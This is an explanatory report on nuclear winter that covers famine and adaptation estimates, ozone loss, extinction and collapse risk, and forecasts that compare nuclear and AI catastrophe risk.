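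Diverting animal feed to people helps far more in a small crisis than in a huge one. With trade stopped and farmers feeding their animals as usual, the world's food calories fall by 8% at 5 Tg. If people eat half of the feed grain, calories rise by 13.5% instead. At 47 Tg the same change reduces the loss from 49% to 37%, but at 150 Tg only from 81% to 77%, because hardly any feed grain grows. Ending household food waste would also help little at 150 Tg, lowering the death toll from 5.3 to 5.1 billion.

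Some of Xia's other choices make the totals too low for today's world. The calculation uses the 2010 population, which was 6.7 billion in the countries covered. Applying the same death rate to the more than 8 billion people alive now would give about 6.5 billion deaths at 150 Tg. The calculation also assumes that irrigation water never runs short. The team used a single crop model, which gives a 7% loss at 5 Tg, compared with an average of 11% across the six models that Jägermeyr's group ran. However, the team overstates the number of people needing food by not subtracting those the explosions would kill, from 27 million in the smallest war to 360 million in the largest.

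Newer work with a different crop model supports the estimates of crop losses. Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, simulated maize at 38,572 places around the world, according to PreventionWeb. Maize production fell by 7% with 5 Tg of soot and by 80% with 150 Tg, and took 7 to 12 years to recover. The group, based mainly at Penn State, includes Xia and the climate modeller Charles Bardeen, so the study tests the crop model more than the climate projections behind it.

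### How far people could adapt

The strongest case for a lower toll comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that studies how to feed people when harvests fail worldwide. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) looked for the best use of the food that would remain in the 150 Tg winter. They used a program to calculate, month by month, how much of each food people should eat, store or give to animals. They report the share of the world's food needs, at 2,100 kilocalories per person a day, that people could meet in the hungriest month.

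With no trade and no adaptation, the estimate was 15%, close to the 19% that Xia's team found under similar assumptions. Each measure below is added to those before it.

| Measures taken at 150 Tg | Needs met without food trade | Needs met with food trade |
|---|---|---|
| People eat grain meant for animals and biofuel, and waste much less | 29% | 52% |
| They also ration stocks for the coldest years and put human needs first | 51% | 69% |
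| They also produce resilient foods on a large scale | 68% | 109% |

Resilient foods are foods that people could still produce in a cold, dark world. Rivers and colleagues include relocated crops that tolerate cold, seaweed farms, and simple greenhouses covering 190 million hectares, an area almost as large as Mexico. They also include sugar made from plant fibre in converted paper mills, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas. In the simulation without trade, each of these fed another 2% to 6% of the world's people. The factory-made sugar and protein helped most in cold countries where the ground froze, while relocated crops, seaweed and greenhouses helped most in the tropics.

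On these figures, trade with rationing would meet 69% of food needs, and creating all five new resilient food industries without trade would meet 68%. Feeding everyone would require both.

Physics doesn't rule this out, but it would be an extraordinary achievement. Rivers and colleagues call their results a best case, which leaves out continued fighting, hoarding, the collapse of banks, frozen water pipes, and any shortage of seed or fertiliser. In the simulation, the new foods arrived too late to prevent much starvation in Nigeria, where the growing season is late and food stocks are small.

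A war between the United States and Russia would also wreck some of the countries best able to build greenhouses and convert factories, so resilient foods would be hardest to produce on a large scale when they were most needed. After a smaller war, the world could manage with more familiar measures. According to Xia's team, even 47 Tg of soot would leave enough food for everyone if people ate all the feed grain, wasted nothing and shared evenly across the world. This would require extreme cooperation but no new technology.

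Farmers could reduce the losses by changing what they plant. Shi and colleagues found that switching to faster-ripening maize as temperatures changed would raise production by 10% over the recovery period. That would help after a small war, but if a large war had cut the harvest by 80%, it would raise production only from 20% to 22% of normal. Seed for those varieties might also be scarce, so the group proposes stockpiling kits of suitable seed and instructions for each region. Jägermeyr and colleagues mention potatoes and beets as substitutes for grain, but they also warn that farmers might lack the seed and the knowledge to grow them.

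### What could push the toll higher

Crop models usually assume that farmers have their normal supplies, but a war that destroyed refineries, ports and chemical plants would leave many of them short of diesel, fertiliser and pesticides. Jehn cites an estimate that losing such supplies could cut food production by up to 70%, partly on top of the losses from cold. If cold took 11% of the harvest and a much milder shortage of supplies took 20% of the rest, the total loss would be about 29%.

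Export bans are the other main danger. Governments restricted exports in the rice crisis of 2007–08, when the shortage was far smaller than any described here, and each ban gave other countries a reason to impose their own. In the trade model that Jägermeyr's group used, countries stop exporting only when their stocks run out. The group calls this assumption conservative, because frightened governments might act much earlier. The complete halt in trade that Xia's team assumes is therefore extreme for a small war but fairly plausible for a large one.

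In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026), Nick Ritchie of the University of York argues that the damage would spread beyond food. Modern societies run their food, water, energy, trade and financial systems with little slack, and each depends on the others. Ritchie thinks that even a limited nuclear exchange could bring soaring food prices, failing water and power supplies and economic shocks far from the fighting, when people most needed their governments to work. Jehn describes a threat to water supplies that researchers have only recently noticed. The ground would freeze deeper than usual in a nuclear winter, which would probably disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

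Many of these failures don't require a nuclear winter. Even if the Los Alamos group is right and the sky stays clear, a war could still close ports, bankrupt insurers and cut off fertiliser supplies. Resolving the soot dispute therefore wouldn't settle whether people far from the war would go hungry. Without large crop losses, though, there would be much more food to share and far less reason for governments to hoard it.

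Researchers at IIASA, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, are trying to combine the two kinds of loss. Their ANFOS project will run many crop models at several levels of soot, allow farmers to change crops and planting dates, and then add shortages of fertiliser, seed and labour. The team's working hypotheses are that adaptation can help only to a limited extent and that broken supply chains could substantially increase losses even with little soot. The team has published conference papers on disrupted trade in food and fertiliser but no crop projections yet.

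ALLFED's optimism and the warnings about collapse both depend on whether institutions would keep working. If they did, people could prevent most of the deaths, but if they did not, the toll could exceed Xia's estimate. Jehn notes that nobody has studied what would make one outcome more likely than the other. Better climate models will not remove this uncertainty, because it depends partly on how markets and trade networks react, and the National Academies regard those reactions as dominated by complex human behaviour.

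### Ozone loss and ultraviolet light

Soot also damages the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The soot heats the stratosphere, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. In *Extreme Ozone Loss Following Nuclear War Results in Enhanced Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Bardeen, Kinnison and colleagues calculated a worldwide ozone loss of 25% with 5 Tg of soot and 75% with 150 Tg. Simulations from 2025 that add chlorine and bromine from burning city materials raise the estimate for 5 Tg to about 40%.

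Soot also blocks ultraviolet light, so more soot doesn't necessarily mean more ultraviolet light at the ground. After the smaller war, the increase starts early and peaks within a few years. After the larger one, the ultraviolet light that causes most sunburn first drops by about 90%, then climbs to 40% above normal after eight or nine years, when the soot has thinned but the ozone has not recovered. In the simulation by Bardeen and colleagues, the UV index in the tropics stays above 35 for four years. The World Health Organization classifies 11 or higher as extreme.

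*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, by Shu Xu and colleagues, estimates that the changes in ultraviolet radiation from 5 Tg of soot would cause between 5,300 and 9,800 extra skin cancer deaths in the first 10 to 15 years, and between about 21,000 and 75,000 over a century. With 150 Tg, there would be about 8,500 fewer skin cancer deaths than normal in the first 15 years, because the soot would block sunlight at first. These estimates assume that people spend as much time outdoors as before and that nobody starves, which is unrealistic for the larger war. Even the highest estimate for a century is close to the number of people skin cancer already kills each year, about 72,000.

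Ultraviolet damage to crops could matter more. Shi and colleagues found that ultraviolet light could cut annual maize production by up to another 7%, with the worst damage six to eight years after the war, as harvests were recovering. The effect on most other crops is still unknown.

### Deaths by soot and by adaptation

The table below shows how many people would be left without food in the second year under Xia's assumptions, and what could reduce that number. The 150 Tg estimates with trade apply percentages from Rivers and colleagues to the same 6.7 billion people, although the two groups set slightly different minimum diets. The figures exclude deaths from the explosions, disease and disorder, as well as the effect of losing fuel and fertiliser, so the toll could be higher than the middle column shows.

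| Soot | No food trade, people eat half of the feed grain | Food moves freely between countries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 255 million | none, if people share food evenly |
| 16 Tg | 926 million | none, if they also halve household waste |
| 27 Tg | 1.4 billion | none, if they share evenly and waste nothing |
| 37 Tg | 2.1 billion | none, if they also eat all the feed grain |
| 47 Tg | 2.5 billion | none, on the same conditions as at 37 Tg |
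| 150 Tg | 5.3 billion | about 2.1 billion with strict rationing, none if resilient foods also succeed |

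## Whether a nuclear winter could be an existential catastrophe

In the worst famine Xia's team simulated, 5.3 of 6.7 billion people run out of food, which leaves about 1.4 billion. That would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors died out too or humanity's prospects were ruined for good. Most writers who have looked into this think the cold would not kill everyone. They disagree more about what might follow, and their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than a million.

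### Why the cold would probably leave survivors

In 2020 the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish considered blast, fallout and cooling in turn, and put the chance that an all-out war between the major powers would cause extinction below 1%. For blast, Ladish supposed that all of the roughly 14,000 warheads then in existence were one-megaton weapons, about ten times the likely average, and that each killed everyone in an area of 155 km². Together they would cover 2.2 million km². Ladish compared this with 10 million km² of urban land, but that figure is 2% of the planet's whole surface, including the oceans. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours uses 3.5 million km², which means the warheads would cover a larger share of urban land than Ladish thought. With 100-kiloton yields, though, today's 12,187 warheads would cover only about 0.4 million km², and no war plan would spread them over the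 cities of every neutral country.

Fallout reaches further. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020) cites a 1983 estimate that a 10,000-megaton war would make about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land lethal to adults. The US and Russian arsenals now hold about a quarter of that explosive power, so simple scaling gives 7.5%. Even in the worst areas, radiation would fall to survivable levels within weeks, according to Ladish, and much of the Southern Hemisphere would get hardly any.

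Cooling is the only one of the three that would affect everybody, though not equally. In the simulations Rodriguez used, a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C, and the tropics and the south by 5 to 10°C. Xia's team found that Australia would produce 24% more food from its main crops and sea fishing in the second year of the 150 Tg winter than in a normal year, assuming farmers could still get fuel and fertiliser. New Zealand, the refuge writers mention most often, imports all of its refined fuel, so its harvests could fall steeply once trade stopped. Even a country that loses most of its harvest can keep millions of people alive.

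Food stocks would feed billions of people for only a few months, but they would last longer if there were fewer survivors. Rodriguez calls the time before they run out the grace period and expects it to last from one year to ten or more after a war that killed 90% of humanity. In that time, people could learn to fish, gather seaweed and grow hardier crops. Between one and two billion people already farm for subsistence, so many survivors would not have to learn from scratch.

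Rodriguez examined two scenarios that included a severe winter. One killed 90% of people and left 800 million. The other added biological weapons, killed 99.99% and left 800,000. She thought extinction within a generation was very unlikely in the first scenario and fairly unlikely in the second. She judged that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. In Xia's worst case 1.4 billion people are left, and more than 99.99% of them would have to die to bring the number down to 80,000.

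Even fewer survivors would be needed to repopulate. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest with enough genetic variety to last, at 100 to 1,000 people. Falling below it would raise the rate of inherited disease but would not make extinction certain. About ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

A simple formula explains much of her confidence. If survivors live in n separate groups, and each group dies out with probability q for reasons of its own, then

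chance of extinction = qⁿ

Suppose 800 million people live in 800 groups of a million, and each group has an independent 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of ten million, the chance rises to 45%, but that assumes a group of ten million will almost certainly fail to keep even a few hundred people alive.

The formula works only if the groups fail independently. If a new disease, for example, had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 1 in 1,000, however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that the winter would strain all of them at once. So nearly all the extinction risk comes from causes that could reach everyone, rather than from local failures such as droughts and feuds.

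Crowding might be one such cause. If only a small part of the world stayed habitable, refugees could overwhelm it, and a single epidemic or further fighting could reach all the survivors. People also overestimate how easy it is to live off the land. The hundred or more men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted for generations. The research behind the optimistic case is limited. Rodriguez spent two to three hours on whether people could farm through a nuclear winter, and calls her work a first step.

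The climate modellers do not expect extinction. Luke Oman, who wrote the 2007 studies with Robock, estimated a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance that 150 Tg of soot would kill everyone. Two colleagues Oman asked thought the chance was very low or close to zero. Some mammals survived the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which Charles Bardeen and colleagues estimated in 2017 put about 15,000 Tg of soot into the air, a hundred times as much.

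This route to extinction depends entirely on how much soot reaches the stratosphere.

### Collapse without recovery

People might survive a nuclear winter but never rebuild. Rodriguez defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's food, water, power, transport and government systems at the same time for more than six months. Her best guess in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) is that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most. Survivors would know that electricity and antibiotics are possible, and they would have manuals and broken machines to copy. During the war in Bosnia, people put car engines in rivers to generate power.

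The population could recover quickly from a 90% loss. At the 1960s growth rate of 2.2% a year, recovery would take about a century. Rodriguez's slower case takes 240 years, but that still implies growth of nearly 1% a year, which is fast for a society of farmers. At 0.1% a year, recovery would take about 2,300 years.

Even a recovery of 2,000 years is short compared with the time between natural disasters large enough to cause human extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated in 2019, from how long the human genus has survived, that the chance of extinction from natural causes is less than 1 in 870,000 in any year. Over 2,000 years, the chance is less than 1 in 400. For collapse to end in extinction this way, recovery would have to take far longer than Rodriguez expects, or the survivors would have to face dangers that earlier humans did not.

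Recovery could be slower for several reasons. Small, isolated populations can lose skills because each generation has fewer learners and fewer good teachers. Rodriguez mentions one group of Tasmanians who seem to have lost the ability to make fire, and Polynesian islanders who forgot how to build boats. A critic of the philosopher Toby Ord argued that inherited blueprints would help only up to the old world's level of technology. Many of today's designs also rely on cheap plastics and fuels that might be scarce. If civilisation collapsed several times, each rebuilding would use up more of the accessible resources. Ord thinks rebuilding would be easier and faster the second time. He seems more likely to be right about a single collapse, since the ruins would hold a lot of refined metal, but the argument about repeated collapses is harder to dismiss.

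The risk of collapse depends less on the soot dispute than the risk of starvation does, because bombs alone could wreck the United States, Russia and much of Europe. Without a nuclear winter, though, Brazil, Australia, Indonesia and most of Africa would still have harvests. They would suffer badly from the loss of trade, but they would probably keep working governments and some industry, so the world would not have to rebuild from subsistence farming.

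### A second disaster

A nuclear war could leave humanity more vulnerable to later disasters. 80,000 Hours has warned that a pandemic during a nuclear winter might cause human extinction. Max Daniel, commenting on Ladish's argument, pointed out that people who permanently lost industrial technology could no longer deflect an asteroid. Daniel thought such a loss unlikely, but he was much less confident of that than he was that some people would survive a war.

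Carl Shulman, who studies global catastrophes and AI, thinks an all-out nuclear war would make it much more likely that a state would release a secret arsenal of biological weapons, including ones designed to start pandemics. The Soviet Union developed such weapons for use in a war of this kind. When the blogger Vasco Grilo asked for evidence that the danger would rise so sharply, Shulman replied without offering any. The idea is plausible, since a government that has lost its cities has little left to protect, but nobody can reliably quantify the risk.

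Future wars could also be larger. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord writes that there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. But he thought stockpiles would now most likely grow. Most of the reassuring arguments above assume arsenals of thousands of warheads. Shulman calculates that the United States and China could build millions in a decade or so if they spent as large a share of their economies on arms as the superpowers did in the 1950s, and put half of that spending into nuclear weapons.

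On the other hand, a war might make people more careful. Survivors might disarm, or technology might advance more slowly, giving governments more time to address new dangers. 80,000 Hours therefore doesn't know whether the net effect on later risks would be good or bad. It now thinks knock-on effects are no more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than the war's direct effects. In an earlier version of its assessment, it estimated that they were ten times more likely to, which suggests there is little evidence either way.

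David Denkenberger, who directs ALLFED, published two models in 2022 in which an all-out nuclear war reduces the value of humanity's long-term future, by 24% in one and 7% in the other. If such a war had a 10% chance of happening this century, the lower figure would mean an expected loss of 0.7%, seven times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war. But the modeled losses can include lasting setbacks short of an existential catastrophe, such as somewhat worse values in the society that follows, so the 0.7% and Ord's estimate do not measure the same thing.

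Biological weapons could be released regardless of how much soot a nuclear war produced. But more soot would make it harder for neutral countries to cope with the resulting epidemic, because people are more likely to die of disease when they are hungry and their governments are failing.

### Where the estimates come from

| Who | Estimate | What it covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1 in 1,000 over a century | any existential catastrophe from nuclear war | a tenth of collapses would be permanent |
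| 80,000 Hours | about 1 in 10,000 over a century | any existential catastrophe from nuclear war | survivors even in a severe winter, and knock-on effects no worse than direct ones |
| Ladish | below 1% | extinction, if the major powers fight an all-out war | people survive even the Robock group's winter |
| Oman | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | extinction, if 150 Tg of soot reaches the stratosphere | expert judgement |
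| Grilo | 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year | extinction between 2025 and 2050 | the record of past wars and the lifespan of mammal species |

Some of these estimates agree better than they seem to. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war of any size in the next century at 20 to 50%. Combined with its 1 in 10,000 figure, this implies that between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000 such wars would be existential catastrophes. With the same chance of war, Ord's figure implies between 1 in 200 and 1 in 500. Both ranges are compatible with Ladish's "below 1%".

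Ord's figure comes from the book *The Precipice* (2020). According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord warned that each estimate in the book could easily be three times too high or too low. Ord later explained that several of them rest on the rough assumptions that a collapse is about ten times as likely as direct extinction and that humanity has a 90% chance of recovering from it. For nuclear war, this gives a 1 in 2,000 chance of direct extinction and a 1 in 200 chance of collapse. A tenth of collapses would be permanent, so the two routes contribute equally. If only 1% of collapses were permanent, as Rodriguez's argument might suggest, the contribution from collapse would fall to 1 in 20,000. Since Ord knows of no mechanism for extinction with current arsenals, the 1 in 2,000 seems to be mostly an allowance for things nobody has thought of.

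Grilo, who published the lowest estimate in 2024, multiplied three numbers:

0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 = 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year

The first is the yearly chance that someone explodes a nuclear weapon in war, which Grilo took from the forecasting site Metaculus. The second is the chance that the resulting soot leaves the world unable to feed everyone, even with equal sharing and no waste. Grilo set the threshold for this at 84 Tg of soot. The third is the chance that such a shortage causes extinction. Grilo then used the death tolls of past wars to estimate the yearly chance of extinction from any war at 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, and took the geometric mean of the two results (the square root of their product), which is 5.93 × 10⁻¹².

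The soot dispute affects Grilo's estimate through the 0.0422. Grilo fitted a wide distribution to two estimates of soot per kiloton that differ by a factor of almost 70. For the hundred-weapon war, they would give about 0.05 Tg and 3.2 Tg, which roughly represent the two sides of the dispute. But even if every nuclear war were certain to cause a worldwide food shortage, Grilo's final figure would rise only about fivefold. Ord's implied figure for direct extinction, 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, is about 840,000 times Grilo's, so no finding about soot could raise Grilo's figure to Ord's.

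Most of the gap comes from Grilo's estimate that a shortage would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. The estimate is based on the typical mammal species, which lasts about a million years and so has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in any one year. A reader objected that this is the risk in an ordinary year, not in a year when most people are starving. Grilo answered that humans are so much safer than other mammals that only a disaster would raise their risk to the ordinary mammal's level. This is a guess. If Oman's range replaces Grilo's estimate, the three numbers multiply to between about 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or very roughly between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 200,000 over a century.

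The estimate from past wars is even weaker. Grilo fitted 111 statistical models to the record, but every model extrapolates from wars that killed at most a few percent of humanity to one that kills everyone. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that such data are mostly unreliable in the extreme range that matters.

Grilo's use of the geometric mean to combine the two results also lowers the estimate. Someone unsure which of two models is right should normally take the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, weighted by how much they trust each model. With equal weights that gives 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 47 times the geometric mean. Another reader argued that if there is even a 10% chance that the true risk is as high as Ord's estimate, the average must be at least a tenth of that estimate, or more than 80,000 times Grilo's. Grilo replied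 that the difficulty of modelling nuclear war makes the risk more uncertain, but not necessarily higher. The reader's arithmetic is correct, but Grilo is right that a high estimate needs some reason behind it before it deserves a 10% weight, and nobody has supplied much of one for direct extinction. A figure near the range based on Oman's judgement is easier to defend than either extreme, though it leaves out collapse and whatever might follow it.

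Grilo goes further and doubts that human extinction would be an existential catastrophe if nuclear war caused it. The Earth should stay habitable for another billion years. If a new species as capable as humans takes 132 million years on average to evolve, the chance that none appears in that time is about 0.05%. The 132 million years is twice the time since the dinosaurs' extinction, so the estimate relies on a single case, which we can observe only because intelligent life did evolve. Most writers on the subject define existential catastrophe to include human extinction.

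### Who would be left to build advanced AI

Shulman agrees that nuclear war alone is very unlikely to cause extinction, but thinks most of the existential risk comes from other outcomes. In the scenario that worries Shulman, a war with Russia destroys most of the NATO economies and the supply chains that make their computer chips. China stays out of the war and comes to dominate the world just as powerful AI becomes possible. Whoever controls such AI might be able to make their rule permanent, so one dictator's values could shape everything that followed. The philosopher William MacAskill has said that whether liberal democracies or an authoritarian state develop general AI could plausibly matter more for the very long-term future than the chance of extinction.

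The argument works only if the war comes before the contest over advanced AI is settled, the war changes who wins, the winner can lock in their rule, and the result is worse than what would have happened without the war. If the chance of such a war is 2%, the chance that it changes the winner is 50%, the chance of lock-in is 10%, and the added chance that the result is permanently terrible is 20%, the combined risk is 1 in 5,000, twice the total risk that 80,000 Hours estimates. These numbers are invented, but none of them is absurd, and the calculation doesn't use a climate model.

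The weak points are whether a war would lead to lock-in and which way it would change values. Grilo would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to lock-in this century were below 1 in 100 million, and thinks anyone worried about permanent dictatorship should work on that directly, since most of the danger does not involve war. Shulman does not think lock-in is a remote possibility if China's government leads the development of general AI. 80,000 Hours thinks the world is better off when liberal democracies have more influence, but admits it cannot judge this without bias. It considers permanent lock-in very unlikely and the effect of a war on values very hard to predict. A war could also damage democracy in the countries that survived it, because plans for keeping a government running after an attack tend to be less democratic than normal government.

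This route exists whether or not cities produce much soot, but the soot would affect which countries emerge strongest. In a 150 Tg winter, China's harvests would fail even if no bomb fell there, and the countries best placed to recover would be in the Southern Hemisphere. Advanced AI might then come decades later, from states that play little part in building it today. If the Los Alamos group is right and the sky stays fairly clear, a great power that stayed out of the war would keep its farms, factories and laboratories. A mild climate outcome therefore makes Shulman's scenario more likely, though it removes the danger of a worldwide winter.

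## Forecasts of AI and nuclear catastrophe and what they rest on

The nuclear estimates above come mostly from individual analysts who defined the outcome in different ways, which makes them hard to compare with estimates for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, has asked the same people about both risks using the same definitions. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counts humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remain.

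### The 2022 tournament

The Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants included 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other risks, and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, mostly over periods of months. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and could win prizes for good written arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the others would forecast, and those who came closest scored best.

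| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Median of experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, while the experts thought AI was more likely to. The experts' estimates of extinction risk were seven to eight times as high as the superforecasters', but both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The superforecasters' ratio is probably more reliable than the percentages behind it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others, and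 general pessimism partly cancels out in a ratio.

Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to kill everyone. For AI, the result is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. For nuclear weapons, it is about 2% and 7%. The extinction forecasts are therefore higher for AI mainly because both groups thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to kill everyone. The low nuclear figures fit the argument that even a severe nuclear winter would leave survivors.

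The soot dispute also affected the nuclear forecasts. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe but by more than seven for nuclear extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the larger gap may reflect disagreement about nuclear winter. Some participants believed that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Some also distrusted the nuclear winter research because many of the researchers had campaigned for arms control.

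Another set of experts might have given quite different answers. The expert medians come from only 13 people on nuclear weapons and about 30 on AI. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider AI an extinction risk.

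Few people changed their minds after four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

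The estimates behind the medians also vary hugely. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* calculated that the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates of extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%. With so much disagreement, a median shows little more than the middle of one group's estimates.

When asked to divide an extra $10,000 between risks, both groups of forecasters gave AI the largest share. But when asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in their final answers. They apparently thought AI had received too little money so far, even though they considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely.

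### Nuclear war before 2045

The Institute later worked with the Open Nuclear Network on a larger study of nuclear risk alone. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median superforecaster gave 1%, and a sample of the US public gave 10%.

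These percentages are similar to the tournament's but refer to a much smaller disaster. Ten million deaths is about an eightieth of the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity. In a war between India and Pakistan, the explosions alone could kill more than 10 million people, but the death toll could exceed 800 million only through famine in other countries.

The experts' 5% works out to about 0.24% a year, roughly twice the 0.11% that the tournament's nuclear experts gave for the larger disaster. The superforecasters' 1% works out to about 0.05% a year, the same rate that the tournament's superforecasters gave for a disaster eighty times as deadly. Taken literally, the superforecasters' figures imply that almost every nuclear war that killed 10 million people would go on to kill 800 million, which few people believe. The two studies used different groups of superforecasters in different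 years, and the more likely explanation is that forecasts this small are accurate only to within a factor of several.

The study is more informative about what could raise the risk. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median participant thought violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert also expected six policies together to halve it. These included a secure network for leaders to talk in a crisis and reviews by each nuclear state of how its weapons might go off by mistake.

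Forecasts for shorter periods have sometimes been higher. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 at 0.35%, about three times the yearly rate that the tournament's nuclear experts gave for a catastrophe. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but the experts had also considered that more likely than an attack.

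### AI forecasts from 2023 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists since June 2025. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026, which are the newest forecasts on the tournament's scale. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the estimates rise to 5% and 10%.

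An overall estimate should lie between the slow and rapid cases. Someone who gave the rapid case a 20% chance and treated everything else as slow would get 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% by 2100. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% would give 6%. Both are well below the 12% from the tournament's AI experts in 2022, although AI has advanced a great deal since then. The choice of panelists may affect a forecast as much as the date they make it.

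In the rapid case, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. Subtracting the median for AI seems to leave about five percentage points for all other causes, which is less than the tournament's nuclear experts gave for nuclear weapons alone. Subtracting medians is only a rough guide, though, and the causes overlap. A nuclear war that began with an AI error, for example, could count as both an AI and a nuclear catastrophe. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without AI.

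The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both groups expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and superforecasters had raised their forecasts more.

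All these forecasts predate the AI advances of autumn 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had published an AI solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, that month. This should raise anyone's estimate of the chance of rapid AI progress, although success in mathematics doesn't mean that AI can do every job. On the panel's figures, a higher chance of rapid progress also means a higher chance of catastrophe.

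Surveys of AI researchers are harder to put on the same scale. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The 5% median is higher than the tournament experts' 3%, but it covers a wider set of outcomes and has no time limit.

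Kauk put the same question to 241 AI language models, and the median answer was 10%. This result adds very little evidence, because the answers were probably based on what people had written, including published surveys.

A 2026 survey of 272 experts uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. But *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* explains that "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale. A single cyberattack that caused $100 billion in losses would qualify, so these figures are not comparable to forecasts of a disaster that kills 800 million people.

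### The evidence behind the two risks

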